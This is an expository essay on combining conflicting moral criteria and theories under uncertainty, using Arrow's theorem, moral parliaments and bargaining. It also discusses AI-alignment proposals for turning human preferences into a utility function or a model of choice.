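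The simulated tally is a heuristic that doesn't fit this description. For example, three patients might all have waited two years for a kidney. Patient A would gain 12 years of life and patient C would gain 10, and neither has dependents. Patient D would gain 8 years and has one dependent. A and C each tie with D, because they get a point for life years and D gets one for the dependent. The simulated decision-maker therefore chooses D half the time against either of them. If each patient had a single score, A and C would both have the same score as D, and so the same score as each other. But when A is compared with C, A is ahead by a point and gets the kidney about 84% of the time.

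This happens because whether a patient gets the point for life years depends on the other patient in the comparison. The two-stage model can only approximate such a tally, although it still predicted the choices better than the weighted sum did. The donor who couldn't rank literacy against longer life, and who still had no preference after a small improvement to one side, showed the same pattern. If real people repeatedly chose like this, it would be better evidence against a single utility function than the accuracy figures are, and researchers could look for it with only three patients.

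## How can several moral rules or outlooks be combined into one verdict?

People who accept several moral rules need a way to decide what to do when the rules conflict. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right has a similar problem, because the theories may recommend different acts. Many proposals for both problems come from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

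### Rules within a single decision

In the kidney example, the weighted sum picked patient A, who would gain four more years of life, and the tally picked patient B, who has a dependent and has waited longer. Lexical priority with life years first also picks A. Under that rule, the hospital would consider dependents only if both patients stood to gain exactly the same number of years.

In a less strict version, the hospital goes through the considerations in order and decides by the first one on which the patients differ enough to matter. If it ignores differences of less than five life years, because doctors can't predict survival that precisely, it moves on to dependents and picks B.

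The five-year threshold is sensible, but it can produce a loop. Suppose three patients would gain 12, 9 and 6 years and have 0, 1 and 2 dependents. The second beats the first on dependents, since a three-year difference is too small to count, and the third beats the second for the same reason. But the first beats the third by six years. The psychologist Amos Tversky described such loops in 1969 and found them in some volunteers choosing between gambles.

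The philosopher W. D. Ross thought people have to judge in each case which of their duties is weightiest. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, helping others and not harming them. He offered no formula for weighing them and denied that they have a fixed ranking. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose should break the promise to help the victims of an accident, but not to do a stranger a slightly bigger favour. The outweighed duty still matters, because the person who breaks the promise may have to make it up to the friend.

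Weighing duties by judgment is close to how many people describe hard choices, and it lets a duty matter more in one case than in another. But if two careful people weigh the same duties differently, they have no calculation to check for a mistake.

### A tally that goes round in a circle

Suppose three patients, X, Y and Z, need the kidney.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained | 12 | 10 | 8 |
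| Dependents | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Years waited | 5 | 3 | 7 |

The patients rank X, Y, Z on life years; Y, Z, X on dependents; and Z, X, Y on waiting time. If the hospital compares two patients at a time and prefers the one who is ahead on more considerations, it prefers X to Y (on life years and waiting time), Y to Z (on life years and dependents), and Z to X (on dependents and waiting time).

The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in elections in 1785. If the hospital drops the loser of each comparison, the order of the comparisons determines who gets the kidney. Z gets it if the hospital starts with X and Y, X gets it if the hospital starts with Y and Z, and Y gets it if the hospital starts with Z and X. The hospital could also end up paying to get back what it already had, like the professor with three contracts.

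If every ranking is equally likely on each of the three considerations, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%, produce a loop. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners whose rankings on intelligence, looks and wealth produced such a loop. Seventeen students had circular preferences, all in the direction that a tally of the three qualities would give.

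The weighted sum can't produce a circular ranking, because it gives each patient a single number. With the hospital's weights of 1, 1 and 0.2, X scores 13, Y scores 12.6 and Z scores 10.4.

### Arrow's theorem inside one person

If a method uses no weights, treats the three considerations alike and the patients alike, and looks only at who is ahead on each consideration, it can avoid the loop only by calling every 2–1 split a tie. Each comparison in the table is a 2–1 split, so the method must decide all three comparisons the same way. We get the loop if the patient ahead on two considerations wins, and the same loop in reverse if the patient ahead on one wins.

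But suppose X is ahead of Y on everything, while Z is behind both on life years and dependents and ahead of both on waiting time. Z then ties with both X and Y. In a consistent ranking, X and Y must therefore be equally good, even though X is better in every respect.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a much more general result about voters, which also applies if we replace the voters with one person's criteria. With three or more options and a finite number of criteria, no method that uses only the criteria's rankings can meet all of these conditions:

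- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every criterion ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion always gets its way whatever the others are.
- The overall ranking has no gaps or loops.

Philosophers have applied the theorem outside politics before. Samir Okasha used it in 2011 to ask how scientists can choose between theories by criteria such as accuracy and simplicity.

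Lexical priority violates the fourth condition, because life years decide every case except ties. This "dictatorship" of life years doesn't wrong the number of dependents the way a political dictator wrongs other citizens, because a criterion isn't a person. It may wrong patients, however, since someone with five dependents would lose the kidney to someone who would live a week longer.

The fifth condition is also open to doubt. The hospital could rank one patient above another only when the first is ahead on everything, which would leave X, Y and Z unranked. It would then need another way to choose, such as a lottery.

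The first condition matters less for some subjects than for others. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting produces no loops if the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. Choices about how much to give to charity may fit this pattern, but choices between patients don't, because patients' life expectancy, dependents and waiting time can vary independently.

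In the eighteenth century, Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a method that does not satisfy the third condition. Under each criterion, an option gets one point for every option ranked below it, and the option with the most points in total wins. X, Y and Z each come first once, second once and last once, so they tie with three points each.

The weighted sum avoids the theorem in a different way, by using the size of differences as well as rankings, such as how many life years separate X from Y. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that this isn't enough unless we can also compare the criteria with one another, for example by treating a dependent as worth one life year. Ross's careful judge also avoids the theorem if she considers how much is at stake on each side. If she considered only which patient ranked higher on each criterion, she too would have to give up one of the theorem's conditions.

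### When the whole theory is in doubt

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss Susan, who must decide how to divide a drug between a human and a chimpanzee. She thinks the chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to matter a great deal or not at all. Giving the whole drug to either would be extremely wrong on one of these views, while splitting it would be slightly wrong on both. Splitting it seems sensible, even though Susan is certain that it is wrong.

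Some philosophers, such as Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, deny that what someone ought to do depends on her confidence in false moral theories. But even if they are correct about what is objectively right, Susan still has to act before she knows which theory is true.

Suppose Ann has 60% confidence in outlook 1, under which option A is 1 point better than option B, and 40% confidence in outlook 2, under which B is 10 points better than A. The simplest method is to follow the outlook she finds most credible, so she picks A. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended this method in 2014. It doesn't require comparing points between outlooks, but it ignores how much is at stake under each.

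It also depends on how we count theories. If Ann realises that outlook 1 comes in two versions, each with 30% of her confidence, outlook 2 becomes her favourite and she switches to B, even though both versions of outlook 1 still favour A and so nothing relevant to this choice has changed. Gustafsson and Torpman replied that two versions count as the same theory if she is certain they will never disagree about any choice she faces. *Moral Uncertainty* responds with the example of someone who has 2% confidence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The versions differ slightly in rare cases, so they count separately, and she has to follow utilitarianism even when all 98 disagree with it.

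A natural fix is to choose the option most likely to be permissible. The verdict then no longer depends on how finely we divide the theories, but the stakes still don't affect it.

### Averaging across theories

MacAskill and colleagues favour maximising expected choiceworthiness when the theories allow it. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory supports an option, measured on that theory's own scale. We average it across theories just as expected utility averages across outcomes. If a point is worth the same in both outlooks, A scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and B scores 0.4 × 10 = 4, so Ann picks B.

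They mainly argue that moral uncertainty should be treated like any other uncertainty. They imagine someone deciding whether to eat chicken. She is sure that eating a person is wrong, but unsure whether a chicken is a person in the morally relevant sense. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be odd if she had to settle that before deciding what to eat.

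It can make sense to give moral claims probabilities even though moral truths, if there are any, couldn't have been otherwise. Mathematical truths couldn't have been otherwise either, yet someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of pi can reasonably pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is a 7.

It is harder to decide whether a point on one outlook should count as much as a point on the other. We could instead rescale the scores so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same on both outlooks. A then scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4, and Ann picks A again. So the verdict depends on how much a point on one outlook counts relative to a point on the other, and neither outlook specifies this.

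### Adding a compromise

Now suppose a third option, C, scores 0.55 under each outlook, on a scale from 0 for that outlook's worst option to 1 for its best. The first two rows of the table show the outlooks' original points.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook 1 (60% confidence) | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Outlook 2 (40% confidence) | 0 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Average of original points | 0.6 | 4 | 2.53 |
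| Average after equalising the scales | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Bargaining product | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |

Neither average picks C. With equal scales, Ann would choose it only if her confidence in outlook 1 were between 45% and 55%.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that leaves more room for compromise. Ann imagines a parliament in which each outlook has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it, here 60 and 40. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. In fact the option with the most votes wins, but this belief gives even a large majority a reason to bargain.

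Without a deal, the delegates expect a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B, which is worth 0.6 to outlook 1 and 0.4 to outlook 2. Outlook 1's delegates, who are the majority, would therefore refuse a deal in which everyone votes for C, because C is worth only 0.55 to them. But a deal with 80 votes for C and 20 for A would be worth 0.64 to outlook 1 and 0.44 to outlook 2. Both sides would gain, and C would win by 80 votes to 20.

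Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% confidence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% that the welfare of all animals does, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. The pie is best according to the theory she finds most credible. The linguine is most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord expect her parliament to choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

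### Bargaining without delegates

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the imagined debate with Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the option with the highest product of gains. Here the gains belong to outlooks instead of people, and we measure them from a "disagreement point", which is what each outlook would get if negotiations failed. Ann's levels of confidence become exponents:

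product = (gain for outlook 1)^0.6 × (gain for outlook 2)^0.4

If disagreement is worth 0 to both outlooks, A and B score 0 because each gives one outlook nothing. C scores 0.55. As in bargains between people, the outlooks' scales don't have to match, so Ann doesn't need an exchange rate between them.

If Ann could only choose one of these three options outright, bargaining would select C even if she were 99% confident in outlook 1, since A leaves outlook 2 with nothing. This would look like a serious fault if Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model did not also allow lotteries. With 99% confidence, the best lottery gives A about a 98% chance and C the rest. With 60%, it gives C an 8/9 chance and A a 1/9 chance. Bargaining then selects C for certain only when Ann's confidence is between 45% and 55%, the same range in which the equalised average selects C. Outside that range, the average switches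 straight to A or B, while bargaining shifts gradually.

Outlooks don't actually negotiate, so nobody can observe the disagreement point, which is what would happen if they failed to agree. It could be the worst available result for each outlook, as it was here, or doing nothing, or a lottery in which the option ranked highest by each outlook has a chance equal to Ann's confidence in that outlook. With that lottery, the bargain changes to about a 79% chance of C and a 21% chance of A. The method avoids an arbitrary exchange rate, but the choice of disagreement point may be just as arbitrary.

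Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise two further objections to their own proposal. The first concerns donors who are unsure whether their money does more good for poor people or for animals. Many of them want to split it. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe splitting in proportion to one's confidence as intuitively attractive, and report that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. If each extra dollar does as much good as the last, bargaining gives the same split. But under bargaining, tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide where the whole sum goes is equally good, and few people who like splitting would be happy with that.

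The second objection is that the verdict depends on whether we consider decisions together or separately. Jenny is equally confident in two outlooks. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to prevent human extinction or to help local homeless people. Each pair below gives the value of one combination of choices on the first outlook, then on the second.

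| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny considers both choices at once, bargaining picks the combination worth 9 on both outlooks. If she considers them separately, the result is a fair coin toss for each, which is worth 0 on average on both outlooks. She can't consider every decision of her life at once, so this is a real problem for bargaining. Averaging avoids it only if she keeps the same exchange rate between the outlooks for both choices. If she equalised the scales separately for each choice, each would be a tie.

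### Must a consistent compromise be a sum?

Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, argue for adding up the outlooks' utilities by applying a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. The theorem applies if Ann's overall preferences and those of each outlook satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and if Ann ranks one option at least as high as another whenever every outlook does. Her overall preferences must then match a weighted sum of the outlooks' utilities, with no negative weights.

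The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Following the most credible theory counts as a weighted sum, because it gives that theory a weight of 1 and the others 0. Bargaining doesn't when there are several decisions, because different decisions can require different weights. For example, if we have equal confidence in two outlooks, the disagreement point is zero for both, and two options are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) to them, bargaining recommends a lottery with equal chances. A weighted sum allows that lottery only if both outlooks have the same weight. If the first option is worth (2, 0) instead, bargaining still recommends equal chances, but a weighted sum allows them only if the second outlook has twice the weight of the first.

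Anyone who rejects the axioms can reject this conclusion. Someone who thinks it fairer to toss a coin between two outlooks than to let one of them win violates the independence axiom. The theorem also does not apply to outlooks with gaps in their rankings or absolute prohibitions, since it assumes that every outlook has an ordinary utility function.

### What people call the best compromise

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compared the sum and the product in an experiment. American participants imagined their local health department was considering three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups. The benefits were lower costs, shorter journeys, shorter waits or longer lives. In one case, a proposal reduced the average cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another reduced it by $51 for each group.

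The first proposal has the higher sum (203 against 153), but the second has a much higher product (132,651 against 10,201). Participants chose the "best compromise". Some saw a bar chart in which the proposal with the highest sum had the largest area, some saw a three-dimensional chart in which the one with the highest product had the largest volume, and others saw both charts or neither. Each condition had 102 people.

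When the methods disagreed, 67% to 76% of answers favoured the product in the three conditions with charts, and 11% to 18% favoured the sum. Even people who saw only the chart designed to illustrate the sum favoured the product more often. Without charts, the figures were 54% and 17%, but people struggled with the numbers alone. When both methods ranked the same proposal first, only 42% chose it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

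The main set of cases used only the values 1, 51 and 101. With those values, the sum and the product strictly favour different proposals only when one proposal is worth 1, 101 and 101 and the other is worth 51 to everybody. Participants might therefore have been choosing the equal split, without doing anything like multiplication. Moore and colleagues found the same preference in a second set with values chosen at random from 1 to 101, so a taste for exact equality can't fully explain it. The product also did better than both a rule that maximises the smallest benefit and a sum with a penalty for inequality. A reluctance to leave any group with almost nothing could still account for much of the result.

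The experiment is good evidence against the assumption that people see adding as the natural way to compromise. It is weaker evidence about moral uncertainty, because a group that gets $1 has grounds for complaint, unlike an outlook in somebody's head. Asking people for the best compromise rather than the right choice may also encourage them to look for a middle option.

The choice of method often doesn't change the verdict. The sum and the product gave different verdicts in 0.7% of cases in a sample of Moral Machine data, and in 15% of cases in a collection of moral dilemmas with lists of the values on each side.

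### Who sets the exchange rate?

Even closely related theories can be hard to put on one scale. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism divides that total by the number of people. If one person in a population of 8 billion gains a unit of welfare, the total rises by 1 and the average by one eight-billionth. Treating a unit of total welfare as equal to a unit of average welfare would give the average view almost no influence on the verdict, but any other exchange rate is hard to justify.

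Some theories may rank acts without any scale for how much worse one is than another. *Moral Uncertainty* suggests that for Kant, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but there is no fact about which of the two gaps is bigger. For such theories, the book recommends Borda's method, with each theory's points weighted by confidence in that theory.

When moral theories have scales that we can't compare, the usual answer is to equalise the scales. One problem is that an option nobody would choose can affect the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker who is torn between two forms of utilitarianism.

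| | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose he has equal confidence in both views. Without the rat experiments, scaling the views to have the same gap between their best and worst options would give cash 0.5, leaflets 0.5 and the disease programme 0.7. Including the rat experiments extends the first column's scale down to −50, which shrinks the differences between the other projects on that scale. Cash now wins with about 0.93 to the disease programme's 0.91, so a terrible option has changed the choice between two good ones. He can avoid this by setting the scales using only options that no other option beats on both views. Bargaining needs a similar restriction if its disagreement point depends on the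 worst option.

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) raises a more general objection that led him to abandon the method he once defended. Suppose Ann has equal confidence in two outlooks and is about to read a new argument that will raise her confidence in one of them to 60%. She will then choose between a bold option, worth 5 according to the outlook the argument supports and 1 according to the other, and a safe option, worth 4 according to both.

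Following the most credible theory means choosing the bold option either way. If outlook 1 is true, the argument has a 60% chance of supporting it, so this policy is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average. The same holds if outlook 2 is true. Always choosing the safe option is worth 4, so the policy is worse on both outlooks. Borda's method and the equalised averages lead to the same mistake if she applies them only to the options available at the time, because with two options they give both outlooks equal stakes.

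An average with a fixed exchange rate avoids the mistake. Gustafsson still thinks any particular rate is arbitrary, and that a universal scale for moral value wouldn't help. Two versions of utilitarianism could agree about every act even though everything matters twice as much on one of them, and the usual arguments for utilitarianism give no reason to prefer either version. He concludes that maximising the average might still be the best approach, provided that each person sticks to the same exchange rates. This is a substantial concession to the utility function. But because the rates are arbitrary, two people with the same confidence in the same theories could reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

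### Splitting up the options

The result of Borda's method depends on how finely we describe the options. Suppose a donor has 70% confidence in an outlook that ranks a literacy programme first, a health programme second and a museum third. She has 30% confidence in another that ranks health first, the museum second and literacy third. Within each outlook, we can score an option by the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it.

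| | Literacy | Health | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One museum option | 0.8 | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| Two equally good museum options | 1.2 | 1.6 | −1.4 each |

Literacy wins if the museum is listed as one option. But if we list opening it on a Monday and opening it on a Tuesday as separate options that are equally good on both outlooks, health wins. The choice between literacy and health shouldn't depend on whether we list the museum's possible opening days separately.

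One reply is to weight the options and make different versions of the same option share one weight, so that the two museum options count as half an option each. The scores then return to what they were. Repeated options can also distort methods that equalise how widely the options are spread around their average, and a similar reply works there. Gustafsson, following a review by Marcus Pivato, objects that nobody has given an independent reason for the weights. Equalising only the gap between the best and worst options avoids the problem of repeated options, since duplicating the museum option changes neither the highest nor the lowest score.

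### Theories that take over

Averaging with a fixed exchange rate has the opposite fault from following the most credible theory. It can let a very unlikely theory decide the verdict if the stakes are high enough under that theory, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. If outlook 2 favoured B by 10,000 points instead of 10, Ann would have to choose B even with only 0.1% confidence in outlook 2. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a woman who is almost certain that insects feel nothing. Because about 10 billion billion insects are alive at any time, averaging leads her to devote nearly all her time and money to relieving their suffering, a project she thinks is probably worthless.

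Equalising the scales prevents it, because an outlook with 1% of Ann's confidence can then never contribute more than 0.01 to any option's score. The parliament also limits extreme outlooks, because higher stakes don't give an outlook more delegates. Bargaining usually limits them too, but not always. Suppose Ann has 99% confidence in outlook 1, which loses 1 point if it gives way and 1,001 points if the outlooks fail to agree. If outlook 2 loses nothing from disagreement, bargaining leads to outlook 2's favourite option.

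Complete protection may not be desirable. Someone who is almost certain of utilitarianism may still be right not to kill one person for a slightly greater benefit to others, because utilitarianism might be false and killing might be very seriously wrong. Her caution and the insect campaign both come from letting high stakes make up for low confidence, so a limit that blocks the campaign may also weaken the caution. The two cases may differ only in that most people already take the wrongness of killing seriously.

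Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead about ordinary risk, which suggests that every method must let tiny probabilities of enormous stakes dominate the decision, refuse a tiny extra risk for an arbitrarily large gain, or allow loops across different choices. Their parliament can produce such loops. Suppose Ann divides her confidence equally between three outlooks, whose rankings of options X, Y and Z follow the same pattern as the rankings of the patients by life years, dependents and waiting time. If each pair comes to a separate vote, the delegates will prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

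## Should a person's values be condensed into one utility function?

A person can use a weighted sum for one decision and a bargain for the next, without recording either. Researchers who want AI systems to act on people's values need something more lasting, because a system will face cases that nobody has asked about. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, points out that most widely used AI systems are built on the assumption that following people's preferences means following their values.

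Sotala, who gave the example of landowners and aeroplanes, has other objections to this assumption. People's preferences aren't consistent enough to fit one utility function. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it, and a simple ranking of outcomes has no obvious place for the second wish. Values also change, and a ranking doesn't show how. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that preferences leave out the "thick" meaning of values. A thick word, such as "betrayal", both describes something and judges it.

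Suppose Ann believes that she should never betray a friend and that she should save the most lives. Her friend Bob inspects ferries, and he has told her in confidence that he approved one without checking it. If she reports him now, he will go to prison, but if she keeps quiet, the ferry will sink and five passengers will die. She could also give him a day to confess before she reports him, at some risk that the ferry will sail first.

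### Adding up partial preferences

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has a plan for turning one person's preferences into a utility function. *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, describes the plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what someone wants from evidence about them. People supply the assumptions and the method, and an AI does most of the inferring.

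The plan starts with partial preferences, which exist in a person's mental model of the world. Each compares situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor, and is weighted by how strongly the person feels it. Armstrong looks for preferences in mental models because he thinks behaviour alone can't reveal them.

Ann has never thought about most of these comparisons, so the AI has to work out how she would answer hypothetical questions. The questions must be short, since a long one could give her a preference she didn't already have. Her answers about very strange situations count for less, because her usual ideas may not apply there.

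Next, the AI groups similar preferences and extends them to every possible situation. A fear of being mugged in a certain alley might become a general dislike of violence and theft. Some preferences are much harder to extend. One critic wanted there to be positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell which physical systems have them. Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't yet do this. He later concentrated on extending concepts, and in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he called this problem in a sense the very centre of making AI safe. A car in a new colour is clearly still a car, but when our understanding of the world changes greatly, it may be unclear how to extend a concept. Ann has a smaller version of this problem, because she isn't sure whether reporting a dangerous friend is a betrayal.

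Preferences about preferences then adjust the weights. If Ann wishes she were more generous, her generous preferences count for more. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's “Research Agenda v0.9”* summarises how the AI sorts the preferences into levels and combines them from the top down, revising its procedure after each level. A higher-level preference doesn't always override a lower-level one. For example, a vague wish to live by some formal standard needn't outweigh a strong love for a particular person.

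Finally, the AI puts the preferences on a common scale and adds them up. In Ann's case, we can score each option from 0 (the worst of the three) to 1 (the best), and give loyalty a weight of 4 and saving lives a weight of 5.

| | Loyalty | Lives | Total | Total if loyalty has weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report Bob now | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Give him a day | 0.6 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Keep quiet | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

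Ann gives Bob a day. Armstrong expects weighted sums to produce many such compromises, because preferences are rarely complete opposites. He suggests even an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online games. But if Ann wishes she were less partial to her friends, and that wish halves the weight of loyalty, she reports Bob at once.

The scale matters as much as the weights. Armstrong provisionally suggests that the scale for each preference should run from the worst result the person could bring about to the best. Suppose the scales span 500 lives and ten friends. Saving five lives then adds 1% of the first scale, and betraying one friend subtracts 10% of the second. With the original weights, reporting Bob adds 0.05 for the lives saved and subtracts 0.4 for the betrayal, so Ann should keep quiet.

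These scales also depend on when the AI sets them, because what a person can still achieve changes from day to day. Armstrong would therefore set them only once. A critic objected that people would almost certainly regret this, which suggests that something is wrong with the method. Armstrong replied that any method based on expected future differences has the same problem. That may be true, but it is also a reason to doubt such methods.

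Preferences about what kind of person to be seem more fragile than preferences about the world, so he suggests combining the former with a smooth minimum instead of adding them. A smooth minimum gives a result close to the lowest score. If both of Ann's principles were part of her identity, reporting Bob and keeping quiet would each score about 0, and giving him a day would score about 0.6.

Whichever formula the AI uses, "never betray a friend" is no longer an absolute rule. Ann gets a definite answer and a method that can handle new cases, but she has to accept that saving enough lives could outweigh any friendship.

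### Why end with a utility function?

Armstrong admits that human preferences are nothing like a utility function. He still wants to end up with one, mainly because he thinks utility functions are more stable than other kinds of goals in agents that can modify themselves. He expects people to start modifying themselves before long, and their preferences to settle down after that. Events also tend to push agents who don't maximise expected utility into doing so. He would rather build an adequate function deliberately than let people's values drift until they become stable.

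Such a drift would probably do the most damage to less explicit preferences. Ann can state her principle about saving lives in four words, but she may never have put into words what she owes a friend who has done something terrible. A tidy system based on her stated principles could easily leave that out. Armstrong is very reluctant to discard any preference completely, because he thinks most AI catastrophes involve utility functions that are too simple. He would rather keep the preference with a tiny weight, which makes little difference to most decisions.

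This is a good argument against condensing one's values too early, but a weaker argument for condensing them into a single function at all. Petersen's proof about incomplete preferences suggests that Ann could be stable, in the sense of avoiding sure losses, without ever deciding how many lives a friendship is worth.

Keeping every preference can also be dangerous. Suppose an AI adds up 1,000 weak preferences, each meant to score between 0 and 1, but a mistake in one definition allows a score of 1,000,000 for making paperclips. The other 999 preferences can add up to at most 999, so the AI makes paperclips. A critic raised this case, and Armstrong agreed. He thinks that a soft minimum is safer than a sum, and that keeping every preference is necessary but not sufficient.

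Another critic pointed out that some values concern how someone decides rather than what happens. For example, Ann might think that she shouldn't even consider selling Bob's secret to a newspaper. To include this value in a utility function, the AI has to translate a judgement about thinking into a score for states of the world, and it could make a mistake each time it translates one. But Armstrong allows the function to depend on the person's own state and history as well as on the rest of the world, so the translation is possible in principle.

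His plan answers some of Sotala's objections. The addict's wish not to want the drug can reduce the weight of the craving, and the AI can extend old preferences to new situations. But the function represents a person at one moment, so it doesn't model how her values change. It also doesn't show what she would value after ideal reflection. The AI would correct preferences based on factual mistakes, but a cruel person's utility function would still favor cruelty.

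### Choosing as if one person faced every life

Cleo Nardo proposes keeping a model of human choice instead of a utility function. *Aggregative principles of social justice* describes a planner who makes decisions for a whole society. The planner imagines that everything that happens to the society's members will happen to one person, then does what a self-interested human would do.

There are several ways to combine the lives. The philosopher William MacAskill imagines living every life in order of birth. Harsanyi imagines a lottery with an equal chance of being anyone. In Nardo's version of Rawls's original position, the planner could turn out to be anyone but doesn't know the probability of being any particular person.

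A utilitarian planner and Nardo's planner use different formulas:

Utilitarian: permitted options = argmax(u∘f)

Nardo: permitted options = Π(ζ∘f)

The function f gives the social outcome of each option. In the utilitarian formula, u gives each social outcome a number, and "argmax" picks the options with the highest number. In Nardo's formula, ζ (zeta) turns each social outcome into an outcome for one person, such as a long sequence of lives. Π, the model of human choice, takes the personal outcome of each option and lists the options a self-interested human might choose.

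Nardo proves that the planner may never choose an act that no human would ever choose. Suppose nobody would torture an innocent person, whatever the consequences for themselves. Then torture is never on the list that Π produces, whichever personal outcomes go with the options, including those that ζ∘f supplies for the planner. The proof works for any ζ, so even a bad way of combining lives can't make torture permissible.

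Maximising a utility function does not rule out torture in all circumstances. If one social outcome has a higher utility than another, we can describe a situation in which torture leads to the better outcome and every other option leads to the worse one. A utilitarian planner would then have to choose torture.

But the guarantee probably covers few acts. People have tortured each other throughout history, and many more might do it under a terrible enough threat, so a realistic model of human choice may not rule out torture. Conversely, if people might choose an act whatever the consequences, the planner is always allowed to choose it. Doing nothing may be such an act, which would protect the planner from impossible demands but also allow the planner to stand by during a catastrophe.

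Ann isn't deciding for a whole society, but we can still apply Harsanyi's lottery to her case. The seven people in the lottery are Ann, Bob and the five passengers. If she keeps quiet, she has a five-in-seven chance of drowning. If she reports Bob, she has a one-in-seven chance of going to prison. A purely self-interested person who cared only about outcomes would report him.

A model of Ann's own choices could also include her reluctance to betray a friend. If she would keep Bob's secret whatever the odds, reporting him is never one of her options. Nardo's method can therefore represent an absolute rule without infinite penalties. But if she would give in to save her own life, the rule is no longer absolute. The method would then permit a coward to report Bob, but might not permit someone braver to do so. This seems wrong, because what Ann owes the passengers shouldn't depend on how brave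 she is.

### Does the planner inherit human mistakes?

Nardo's planner and a utilitarian planner will always permit the same options if three conditions hold. The human in the model must maximise a personal utility function, v. The utility of the combined lives must match the way of combining them, so that it is the sum of the separate utilities for lives in sequence, or their average for an equal lottery. And social utility must be that same sum or average. For three lives in sequence:

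v(life 1, then life 2, then life 3) = v(life 1) + v(life 2) + v(life 3) = u

An option that maximises one side also maximises the other. Living every life in turn gives the same verdicts as total utilitarianism, and the lottery gives the same verdicts as average utilitarianism.

Real people don't quite meet these conditions. Most would rather read *Moby Dick* and then *Oliver Twist* than read *Moby Dick* twice, so the value of an experience depends on what came before it. People also tend to prefer lives that improve. Someone who hated decline might prefer living two lives worth 49 each to living one worth 60 and then one worth 50. A planner who applied that preference to two people would choose the outcome that was worse for both. Nardo accepts that this can happen but thinks human psychology limits how bad the results will be.

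Loops, biases and inconsistencies in a person's values carry over too, and Nardo considers this the most serious objection. In an airbag experiment that Sunstein discussed, most people chose a car in which 200 drivers would die in every 10,000 serious accidents over one in which 101 would. A planner who copied their choice would let 99 more drivers die.

A critic asked Nardo why a moral theory should copy real behaviour, and gave the familiar argument that morality can't require irrationality and so must obey the axioms. Nardo replied that utilitarians have a similar problem, because they need a utility function for each person before they can add anything up, and irrational people don't have one. Utilitarians could correct people's mistakes first, but Nardo's planner could use the same corrected model. Nardo would rather not correct too much, because a heavily idealised human might be so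 alien that it would be unclear why her choices had any moral authority. The critic had no firm answer, and agreed that the case for the axioms is less clear if there are no objective moral truths.

People's mistakes can still do harm, despite Nardo's reply. If most people choose the more dangerous car because they have misapplied a rule about betrayal, a planner has a good reason not to copy them.

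Copying has one large advantage. Nardo only has to predict what people might choose, which is a factual question, whereas Armstrong has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. But a prediction alone can't show which choices are mistakes.

### Learning norms instead of values

In *Learning Normativity*, Abram Demski proposes that AI systems should learn norms, meaning standards of correct behaviour, instead of a final utility function or a fixed model of choice. Norms come out of complicated negotiations between people, so they may not maximise any set of values. A system can learn a lot about norms from what people do, but not everything, because people often break their own norms.

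Demski's main example is language. Children learn to speak correctly from adults who make mistakes and can't state all the rules of grammar. The rules people can state are useful but have exceptions. People are also better at recognising correct sentences than at producing them, so they can often hear their own mistakes and fix them.

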